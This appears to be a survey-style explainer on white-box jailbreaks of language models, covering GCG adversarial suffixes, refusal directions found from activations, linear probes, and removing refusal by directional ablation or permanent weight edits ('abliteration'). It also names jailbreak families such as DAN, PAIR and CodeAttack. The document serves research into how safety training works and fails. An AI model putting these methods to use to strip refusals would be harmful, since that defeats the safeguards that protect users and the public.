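# Using Internal Representations to Guide White-Box Jailbreaks of Language Models

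## Refusal training and attacks that look only at the output

A jailbreak is an input or intervention that makes a language model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, often as role-play scenarios. Since 2023 researchers have also found them by automatic search. In the standard search, they evaluate prompts only by the model's output and look for one that makes the model begin its answer with words of agreement. Newer attacks use interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. Researchers locate the internal state that accompanies a refusal, then either edit it directly or search for a prompt that changes it.

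### From tokens to activations

A chat model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It produces an answer by repeating that prediction, each time with its own latest token added to the text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out the computation in between. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their result to the vector:

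$$x_i^{(l+1)} = x_i^{(l)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ as it enters layer $l$, and $a$ and $m$ are the contributions of attention and the MLP. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they call its value at a given token and layer an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for each token in its vocabulary.

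Because each part of the model only adds to a shared stream, as *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) explains, a researcher can isolate one part's contribution and change it alone. Each activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so a string appended to a request cannot alter the activations at the request's own words and can only alter what the model computes after them.

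Before a user's message reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed format with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The template often puts general instructions, called the system prompt, before the message. The markers after the user's text are the last tokens the model processes before it starts to answer, and they seem to play a large part in refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models refused harmful requests less reliably without these markers.

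### How training produces refusals

A language model that has only been pretrained on large amounts of text does not reliably refuse harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) tested the base version of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on 330 harmful instructions. A GPT-4 judge rated 68.6% of its answers harmful, compared with 0% for the safety-trained chat version. Developers usually train a base model to refuse in two stages. First, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example answers, including refusals. Then preference training or reinforcement learning teaches it to favor better answers over worse ones.

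For years, developers trained models either to comply with a request or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI moved away from this with GPT-5. The training reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a model can earn reward for a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail. The model is still meant to refuse outright when no partial answer would be safe. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra still describes a refusal boundary, which the model can make more conservative for users flagged as high-risk. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and offline detection, so an attack that gets past the model's refusals may still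 be caught. The open models used in most jailbreak research lack these additional safeguards.

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment to find which weights carry the effects of this training. In two pairs of models, the researchers moved weight matrices from a safety-trained model into its counterpart without safety training. Refusal transferred mainly with the MLP weights. Moving more of them sometimes reduced refusal, so their effects are not simply additive.

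Refusal training mostly affects the first few words of the output. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of the cases that Qi and colleagues tested. When they forced the base model, which had no safety training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they instead filled in the first tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to more than half. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, because people rarely write example answers that start to comply and then refuse.

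Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain mathematically why training changes little after the opening of a refusal. After an opening such as "I cannot", the base model already predicts the rest of a refusal quite well, so training has little left to correct. If the base model gives the next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its prediction with respect to the weights stays below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a constant, and it vanishes as the prediction nears certainty. The proof assumes near-certainty, but real refusals can be worded in many ways, and Lyu and colleagues treat token probabilities of around 0.5 as already high, so the theorem describes a tendency and not an exact law. They also found that protecting the opening may not be enough, because a short harmful span inserted far into a refusal could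 still make the model comply.

### White-box and black-box access

White-box access means having the model's weights, which lets someone run the model on their own machines, read every activation, compute gradients, and alter the template or the weights. Black-box access means only sending and receiving text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Llama, Gemma or Qwen has white-box access to it, while outsiders normally have only black-box access to ChatGPT or Claude. Some services have offered a little more. In 2024, Qi and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic's interface let users write the beginning of Claude's answer.

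White-box attacks require a model's weights, so attackers who don't have them work on a substitute model. Gray Swan's *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* describes how researchers optimise a string on an open model and then try it on a closed one. On an open model, an attacker may not need a special prompt, because fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, six training steps raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

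### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Most of this work builds on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG is also the baseline for nearly every later attack, and *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it as the representative attack of its type.

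GCG leaves the request as it is and appends an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that the search is free to change. The attacker fixes a target opening for the answer: "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. The loss, the number that the search tries to make small, is the negative log-probability of that opening:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y^{*}\mid q,s) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H}\log p\left(y^{*}_{j}\mid q,s,y^{*}_{<j}\right)$$

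In this formula, $q$ is the request inside its template, $s$ is the suffix, and $y^{*}$ is the target opening of $H$ tokens. The loss would be zero if the model were certain to begin its response with $y^{*}$. Zou and colleagues targeted an opening instead of a complete harmful answer because a request has many possible answers, and a full answer would tie the suffix to one request. The opening restates the request because a suffix that changed the subject to something harmless could also make the model begin with "Sure".

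Because tokens are discrete, the search has to swap whole tokens rather than adjust the suffix slightly, as image attacks adjust pixels. A suffix of twenty tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 give 600,000 possible single swaps, and testing each one exactly would take a full run of the model. GCG instead uses one backward pass to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the token choices, which gives an estimate of how much each swap would lower the loss. The estimate is often wrong because it is a linear approximation to a large change, so GCG uses it only to make a shortlist. It then runs the model on a random sample of candidates from the shortlist, keeps the best one, and repeats the process.

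That testing makes the method slow. Zou and colleagues call the forward passes "by far the dominant computation". In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure the computation by counting arithmetic operations. In their set-up, a single GCG step takes about as much computation as 130 forward passes over the prompt, before the model generates any answer for a judge to read. Each step changes only one token of the suffix, which Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024) identify as a cause of GCG's inefficiency in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*.

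Attacks that need no gradients used less compute in the same comparison. To reach a 50% success rate on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations per request. An attack in which a second model rewrites the prompt needed 39 trillion, and a set of ready-made templates needed 23 trillion. The comparison somewhat disadvantages GCG, because Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped every attack after ten steps, while Zou and colleagues had run GCG for 500.

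With those 500 steps, GCG worked well on the models of its time. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a single suffix fitted to 25 harmful requests also succeeded on 84% of 100 new ones. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there, reached 35%.

### Why an answer can open with "Sure" and still refuse

GCG's loss covers only the opening of the response. Qi and colleagues call such a target a surrogate, because the attacker wants a harmful answer but optimises for something that often precedes one. Models tend to continue as they began, but the request is still in the context, and a model can still refuse after the opening. Jia and colleagues give an example of a response that matches the target opening and then declines. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, describe the same failure and a subtler one, in which the model agrees, names a dangerous function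 in its code, and then writes a harmless version of it.

The loss can also be low when the model is likely to refuse from the first word. In *Don't Say No*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) attribute this to averaging the loss over the target's tokens. Suppose a target has ten tokens. One suffix gives the first token, "Sure", a probability of 1% and, once "Sure" is in place, gives each of the other nine 99%, for an average loss of about 0.47. Another suffix gives all ten tokens 60%, for an average of about 0.51. The search selects the first suffix because its loss is lower, even though the model will say "Sure" only once in a hundred attempts.

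Zhou and colleagues looked for this mismatch in a pilot run of 500 GCG steps, sampling 50 suffixes every 25 steps. The suffix with the lowest loss was not the one that bypassed the most refusals, either at the end or over the whole run. The experiment is small, but it directly tests GCG's assumption that a lower loss means a better attack.

### Counting successes

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the judge as a function that takes a request and an answer and returns 1 or 0. People often judge doubtful cases, but for large numbers of answers researchers mostly rely on two kinds of automatic judge.

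A phrase check counts an answer as a success if it contains none of the stock refusal phrases on a list. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reproduces one such list of 29 entries, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and the bare word "illegal". A harm classifier is a second model that labels answers by whether they contain harmful content. Arditi and colleagues report both because a phrase check doesn't measure whether an answer is coherent or harmful. It counts an answer that keeps repeating its own title as a success, but not one that gives full instructions and adds that they are illegal. The two methods can therefore give different results for the same answers.

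The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 57% chance of working at least once in eight tries, and papers have reported both kinds of figure under the same name. Zou and colleagues drew eight answers from Google's PaLM-2 for each request and counted a success if any complied, while for ChatGPT they made the output deterministic. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and the judge measures it properly.

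### Words or internal state

These weaknesses of GCG are a reason to target the model's internal activations instead of its output. Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, keep GCG's token swaps but drop the target opening. They search for tokens that move the model's activations into an acceptance subspace, the region in which the model does not treat a request as one to refuse. They report success rates of 80–95% on small open models, in minutes or seconds, where existing methods took hours or failed. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) also tries internal targets, on the grounds that GCG needs an extremely large amount of compute.

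Several kinds of study provide evidence, of varying strength, on whether targeting a model's internal state works better, or takes less computation, than targeting its output. Measurements of activations can reveal a refusal direction, along which refused and answered requests differ, but that difference may not cause the refusals. Editing the activations tests whether it does, though Winninger and colleagues warn that edits may push the model into states that no ordinary prompt would produce. The most direct evidence comes from a search that must produce actual text, provided that the internal target and GCG are compared on the same models and requests, with the same judge and computation budget.

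## What activations look like when a model meets a harmful request

Researchers test whether harmful requests produce distinctive activations by running a model on harmful and harmless requests and recording the activation at the same position each time. They usually choose the last token before the answer, where the activation can depend on the whole request.

### The difference in means

The simplest comparison is to average each set and subtract:

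$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for request $x$, $H$ is the set of harmful requests and $B$ is the set of harmless ones. The vector $r$ points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and its length is the distance between them. Arditi and colleagues used 128 requests of each kind and computed one such vector for every layer and every template token after the request. They chose among these vectors by testing how each changed the model's refusals.

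A real activation has thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose two harmful requests give the activations (4, 5) and (6, 5), and two harmless ones give (1, 1) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), so $r$ = (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by that gives a direction of length one, $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activation (4, 2) has the projection

$$\hat r \cdot (4,2) = 0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 2 = 4.0$$

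The harmful average projects to 7 and the harmless average to 2. The halfway point is 4.5, so the new request falls just on the harmless side.

Many papers instead report cosine similarity, which is the projection divided by the activation's length and runs from −1 to 1. This discards the activation's length, so in the example, (4, 2) and the harmless average (2, 1) both have a cosine of 0.89 with $r$, although their projections are 4 and 2. The choice of boundary also matters. Winninger and colleagues define one version of the acceptance subspace as the region where the projection is negative. No point in the example has a negative projection, not even the harmless ones, so this definition works only in models where zero lies between the projections of the harmful and harmless groups.

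Cosines in real models are much smaller, because an activation also carries a lot of information unrelated to refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) reports cosines of about 0.03 for benign requests and 0.34 for harmful ones in Llama-3.1-8B. Questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that the model refused most of the time scored 0.11 to 0.12. In multiple-choice form, the same questions scored below 0.04, and the model almost never refused them. The topics were the same, so the direction cannot simply measure how dangerous a topic is. The pattern was much weaker and noisier in the paper's second model, Qwen3-8B.

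Adversarial suffixes have a similar effect. In a small Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues found that a successful suffix lowered the cosine similarity between harmful requests' activations and the refusal direction almost to the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. They tested only one successful suffix.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. It computes

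$$p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until $p$ is high for one group and low for the other. The boundary $p = 0.5$ is flat: a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in thousands. The difference in means joins the centres of the two groups, whereas a probe looks for whatever direction best separates them.

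Winninger and colleagues trained probes on 60 matched pairs of requests. They took each harmful request from an existing dataset and changed as few words as possible to make it harmless. For example, a plan for hacking into a government database became a plan for securing one. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, the probe's accuracy was 79% at the first layer, 95% at the third and between 97% and 100% from the fifth onwards. The trained weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference in means, and the offset was close to zero, so the two methods find much the same boundary in these models.

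These accuracies are weaker evidence than they appear. Winninger and colleagues describe searching over training settings for each layer but do not mention testing on a separate set of requests. Each activation in this model is a vector of 2,048 numbers, and with that many dimensions a flat boundary can nearly always separate 120 points, even with random labels.

Other studies did test their probes on new requests. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports 0.946 on held-out prompts at a middle layer. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tests a harder task, distinguishing ten categories of harm using only harmful requests. A linear readout trained on more than 10,000 requests averaged 0.937 on 982 new ones, compared with 0.497 after the researchers shuffled the labels,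 so the activations do contain this information. But the same readout reached 0.903 at the first block, where the model has done little more than look up the words and combine them once, so much of what a probe detects may be vocabulary.

### Agreement across layers, and the direction as words

It makes sense to speak of one refusal direction only if different layers separate the two groups in related ways. Winninger and colleagues compared the directions from different layers in four small models and found that the cosines between those from later layers approached 1. A probe trained on one late layer also classified activations from other late layers accurately. The agreement began about two-thirds of the way through each model, although developers had used different methods to train the models to refuse. Some agreement is expected, because whatever earlier layers write to the residual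 stream stays there unless something cancels it.

The logit lens gives a rough idea of what the direction means. A model scores possible next tokens by multiplying its final activation by a matrix $W_U$. The logit lens applies the same matrix to another vector, here $\hat r$, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. In the later layers of Llama 3.2 1B, Winninger and colleagues got "cannot", "neither", "never", "refused" and "illegal", along with the Vietnamese words for "not" and "I". In the last layers the top token was "I", which fits because this model usually begins a refusal with "I can't".

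The lens is less reliable in early layers, where activations are not yet in the form that $W_U$ is meant to decode. Epifantsev and colleagues used a variant, the tuned lens, which learns to translate each layer's activations into the form used at the last layer. With open-ended questions, the probability of the token that starts a refusal rose gradually from about a third of the way through the model, and it rose further for questions the model usually refused. With multiple-choice questions, it stayed near zero at every layer.

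Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, used the lens to work out which parts of a model produce this refusal signal. They scored an activation by comparing its support for refusal words with its support for words of compliance:

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

Here $z(h)$ contains the vocabulary scores that the lens gives for $h$, and $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ are the two lists of words. The score after a component acts, minus the score before, shows how much that component pushed towards refusal. Weng and colleagues measured this in 18 pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-trained version. They also trained probes for harmfulness on each component's output.

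Probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, most easily in the output of the attention layers, and further training did not make it systematically easier. But further training did increase the MLPs' contribution to the push towards refusal words in all 18 pairs, and the share of that contribution coming from the last quarter of the network rose from a median of 23% to 64%. This fits *Localizing Safety Alignment*, which found that refusal moves between models mainly with the MLP weights. Weng and colleagues generally ran the base models without a chat template, which could account for some of the difference, but the MLPs' contribution also grew in all six pairs tested on identical input. In six models that reason before answering, the push towards refusal stayed weak during the reasoning and jumped just before the answer.

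### Harm, phrasing and topic

A probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones without detecting harm, because the two sets usually differ in other ways too. Most studies take their harmful requests from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published with GCG, and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Winninger and colleagues found that 46% of AdvBench concerns cybersecurity and that many of its requests are near-duplicates. The difference between the mean activations for AdvBench and Alpaca will therefore partly reflect the topic of hacking and differences in style between the two datasets.

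Their matched pairs remove differences in style but not the emphasis on hacking, because the harmful half of each pair also comes from AdvBench. This bias showed up when they searched for prompts using these probes as the target. When asked about bombs, the models often wrote a Python class named "Bomb".

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how much probes depend on such differences. Their probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the collections used in training. On harmful requests from two other collections, accuracy fell to between 0% and 43% across seven models, so the probes labelled most of these requests harmless. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar collections.

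The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each request and kept the rest of the wording, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these requests correctly and labelled the rest harmful. When the researchers rephrased the same harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

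This is good evidence that a high probe score does not prove that a model represents harm, but it does not show that models lack such a representation. The same models answered correctly at least 96% of the time when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether a request was harmful. Accuracy near zero on a new collection may also mean that the whole collection has shifted to one side of the probe's boundary, with harmful requests still scoring higher than harmless ones. The probes had the same problem on base models, so Weng and colleagues' finding that harmfulness is detectable before safety training could partly reflect phrasing.

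The broader difficulty is that separation in the activations is only a correlation. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of harmful requests written in code, withdrew a probe result because its researchers had shown that the probe's output correlated with the content of a request, but had not shown by intervention that the model used that information. Their standard was the work of Arditi and colleagues, who selected directions by their effects. They had not met it, so they reported only how the models behaved.

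### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Arditi and colleagues found a direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, but they called it a refusal direction because of its effect on the model's answers. They acknowledge that it could instead represent "harm" or "danger". These possibilities are hard to tell apart in ordinary data because a well-trained model refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones.

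*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* examines harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones it refused. It compares the activations for each with those for two reference groups, refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, at both the last token of the user's text and the last token of the template. At the end of the user's text, the activations were closer to the group that matched the request's content, so an answered harmful request resembled the refused harmful ones. At the end of the template, they were closer to the group that matched the model's response. This pattern appeared in all three models tested.

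The difference in means at each position gives two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Their average cosine similarity in Llama 2 was only about 0.1, and a steering experiment also supported the distinction. Jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes or hand-written templates generally lowered the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal sometimes stayed high. Persuasive rewording could lower the harmfulness signal itself.

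Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, followed this up and found the same structure in five model families. They add that the separation depends on depth. In Llama-3.1-8B the harmfulness and refusal directions are closely aligned in the middle layers and nearly at right angles in the late ones, which a single average would hide. They also placed successful prompts from three kinds of jailbreak on the two directions:

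| Jailbreak | Harmfulness signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, which gives the model a persona | High | Suppressed |
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request | Suppressed | High |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Once the model was writing its answer, both signals became strong again for DAN and PAIR, and moderately strong for CodeAttack. The PAIR result is hard to reconcile with the usual interpretation that a high reading on the refusal direction means the model is about to refuse, because these prompts should then have failed. Chua and colleagues built their directions from AdvBench and ordinary chat, so their harmfulness direction may include some of the differences in topic and style that misled Wang and colleagues' probes.

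*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* treats it as an open question whether a given attack disrupts only the model's use of the harmfulness signal or damages the signal itself. Refusal rates alone cannot show which has happened. If only the use is disrupted, the model would need a better link between the signal and refusal. If the signal is damaged, it would need more or better safety training data.

The token at which activations are measured also matters. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) copied activations from harmful prompts into matching harmless ones to see which copies caused a refusal. The effect was strongest just after the harmful word and weaker at the last token, where most studies measure activations. A suffix cannot change the activations at tokens before it, so a measurement at the last token can miss a signal that is still present earlier in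 the prompt.

Refusal may also involve more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled the rest, so a single direction describes safety refusals better than it describes refusals in general. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of directions, with up to five dimensions, that control refusal.

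None of these signals shows whether a model would give a harmful answer if it did not refuse. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that researchers could impair a model's ability to write harmful answers without impairing its ability to refuse, and could impair refusal without impairing harmful answers. A prompt that moves an activation away from refusal may therefore still fail to produce a harmful answer.

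### Where jailbreak prompts lie

An attack can search for a prompt that reaches an acceptance subspace, but successful jailbreaks may not all end up in the same place. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang et al., 2026), a paper on defences, plotted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on seven families of jailbreak and several sets of benign requests. It used principal component analysis to show only the three directions along which the activations varied most. The jailbreak families occupied different regions and spread out to different degrees. Some overlapped with benign requests, including harmless questions that sound dangerous. No single region of the plots contained all the jailbreaks without also including benign requests.

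Dang and colleagues note that the plots alone are not enough to tell whether the families share a safety direction. The directions along which prompts vary most may reflect length, language or format, so the plots could miss a smaller difference that matters for refusal. Scattered clusters also do not rule out a flat boundary like the one a linear probe draws, because many clusters can lie on the same side of it.

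## What happens when the refusal direction is removed or added

To test whether a model's refusals depend on the refusal direction, researchers edit each activation's component along that direction, keep the prompt the same, and check whether the answers change.

### Two ways to edit an activation

Directional ablation removes everything an activation has along a chosen direction. For an activation $x$ and a direction $\hat r$ of length one,

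$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot x)$$

In the two-number example above, $\hat r$ was (0.6, 0.8), and the new request had the activation (4, 2) and a projection of 4. Ablation turns it into

$$(4, 2) - 4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, -1.2)$$

which has a projection of 0.6 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 1.2 = 0. The harmful average (5, 5) and the harmless average (2, 1) both become (0.8, −0.6). They differed only along $\hat r$, so nothing now separates them.

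Steering by addition shifts every activation by the same vector. Adding $r$ = (3, 4) to the harmless average (2, 1) gives the harmful average, (5, 5), so the later layers receive roughly what a harmful request would have given them. Subtracting $r$ does the reverse, but it removes the same amount from every activation, even those that had little along the direction. Ablation avoids this by removing only the component each activation has along the direction.

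### Thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues tested ablating and adding the refusal direction in 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they chose the candidate vector that best removed refusals when ablated and best caused them when added, while changing other behaviour as little as possible. They ablated it at every layer and token so that later layers could not reintroduce it, but added it at only one layer.

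The researchers then tested the chosen vectors on requests not used to select them. Without an edit, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the vector removed most of these refusals, and the models wrote answers that a harm classifier labelled unsafe. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

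These results are much stronger evidence that the direction controls refusal than a probe's accuracy would be. A direction that only reflected the topic or style of the two datasets would be unlikely to stop refusals when removed and cause them when added. But Arditi and colleagues searched for a vector with these effects, and they describe the result as an existence proof, which shows that one direction can control refusal but does not rule out others.

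### The same edit in the weights

If no component writes anything along $\hat r$ to the residual stream, no activation can have a part along $\hat r$. Ablation is therefore equivalent to changing each matrix $W$ that writes to the stream:

$$W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W$$

This permanent version of the edit, which practitioners call abliteration, needs no gradient-based training and no examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues estimate that the computing costs less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

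They measured how often the edited models gave harmful answers to 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set with its own harm classifier. The table shows success rates in percent, with the model's default system prompt unless the column heading says otherwise.

| Model | No attack | Weight edit | Weight edit, no system prompt | GCG, a new suffix for each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 | 34.5 |
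| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 | 83.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 | not tested |

On Qwen, using the same edit for every request worked about as well as running a separate GCG search for each one. On Llama 2, the edit did worse than GCG when the model had its system prompt, which explicitly tells it to avoid harmful content. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the edited model still follows instructions, including this one. An attacker with the weights can delete the system prompt, but there are no GCG results without it for comparison. Even without the system prompt, 20% to 39% of requests did not get an answer that the classifier counted as harmful.

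The edit did little damage on most standard tests. In the largest model of each family, scores for general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. Its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss.

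Ablating the refusal direction may have other side effects that standard tests miss, and their size depends on the model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether models could still judge actions as right or wrong after the refusal direction was ablated. In OLMo-3-7B, ablation removed all refusals and changed accuracy by only two points, although this model had refused just 25% of the requests before the edit. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while ablating random directions left it at about 75%.

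### How a suffix weakens the direction

A successful adversarial suffix lowers the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues looked for the model components responsible for this drop. Each attention layer contains several heads, which bring in information from different earlier tokens. They picked the eight heads whose outputs had the largest projections onto the refusal direction when a small Qwen model processed harmful requests.

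These heads wrote much less along the refusal direction when the suffix was present. Their attention also moved from the request to the suffix, which did not happen with random suffixes of the same length. This suggests that the suffix works by changing which words supply information to the last token, although the evidence comes from measurements rather than interventions.

Epifantsev and colleagues did intervene in a similar case, where a multiple-choice format keeps Llama-3.1-8B from refusing hazardous questions. When they switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letter, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the token that starts a refusal rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. So choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the letter remained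 far more likely, and these heads can account for only part of the format's effect.

### Directions found by gradient

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues did not rely on the difference in means. They trained the direction itself by gradient descent and kept the model's weights fixed. They minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{1}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablate}} + \lambda_{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} + \lambda_{3}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

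The first term is low when the model answers harmful requests with the direction ablated, and the second is low when it refuses harmless requests with the direction added. The third penalises any change that ablation makes to the model's answers to harmless requests. The constants $\lambda$ set the relative weights of the three terms.

In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, ablating the trained direction removed refusals about as well as ablating the difference in means, and it lowered TruthfulQA scores 40% less on average across seven models. Qwen2.5-14B scored 70.8 before any edit, 63.3 after ablation of the difference in means and 67.9 after ablation of the trained direction. Much of the loss that Arditi and colleagues saw may therefore come from how they estimated the direction, not from removing refusal itself.

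Wollschläger and colleagues next asked whether a whole region of directions would work. They looked for perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of length one such that every direction in the cone

$$\left\{\textstyle\sum_{i} c_i b_i \;:\; c_i \ge 0\right\}, \quad \text{leaving out the zero vector,}$$

controls refusal. In two dimensions, the cone between (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains every vector without a negative coordinate, including the example's (0.6, 0.8). The weights $c_i$ cannot be negative because reversing a refusal direction would push the model towards compliance.

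To test each cone, the researchers sampled 256 directions from it and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As the number of dimensions grows, more of the sampled directions have little effect, so the claim that every direction in a cone controls refusal becomes less accurate. This happens at fewer dimensions in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, results became much worse beyond four dimensions.

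### Perpendicular directions can still interact

If ablating either of two perpendicular directions stops a model from refusing, it is tempting to conclude that the model has two separate refusal mechanisms. The algebra seems to support this. When $r \cdot v = 0$, removing $v$ leaves the projection onto $r$ unchanged:

$$r \cdot \big(x - v\,(v \cdot x)\big) = r \cdot x$$

Ablating a direction $v$ leaves the activation's component along a perpendicular direction $r$ unchanged at the point of the edit, but it can change that component in later layers. For example, if a later MLP writes along $r$ only when the activation's component along $v$ is large enough, ablating $v$ can also stop that MLP from writing along $r$.

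Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means and ablated each in turn. Either ablation weakened the other direction in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ pass if ablating one never changes how strongly the other appears, at any layer $l$:

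$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{ablate }\mu}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{ablate }\lambda}, \mu\big)$$

They added a penalty for violating this condition to the loss and found several directions that nearly met it and still removed more refusals than random vectors did. Each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together steadily raised the success rate, and ablating four together worked better than ablating the difference in means. Ablating differences in means from several layers together did not produce such a gain.

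This is good evidence that refusal in that model depends on more than one mechanism, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers trained all the directions on the same target answers, which they had generated by editing the model along the difference in means, and they enforced independence only at the last token.

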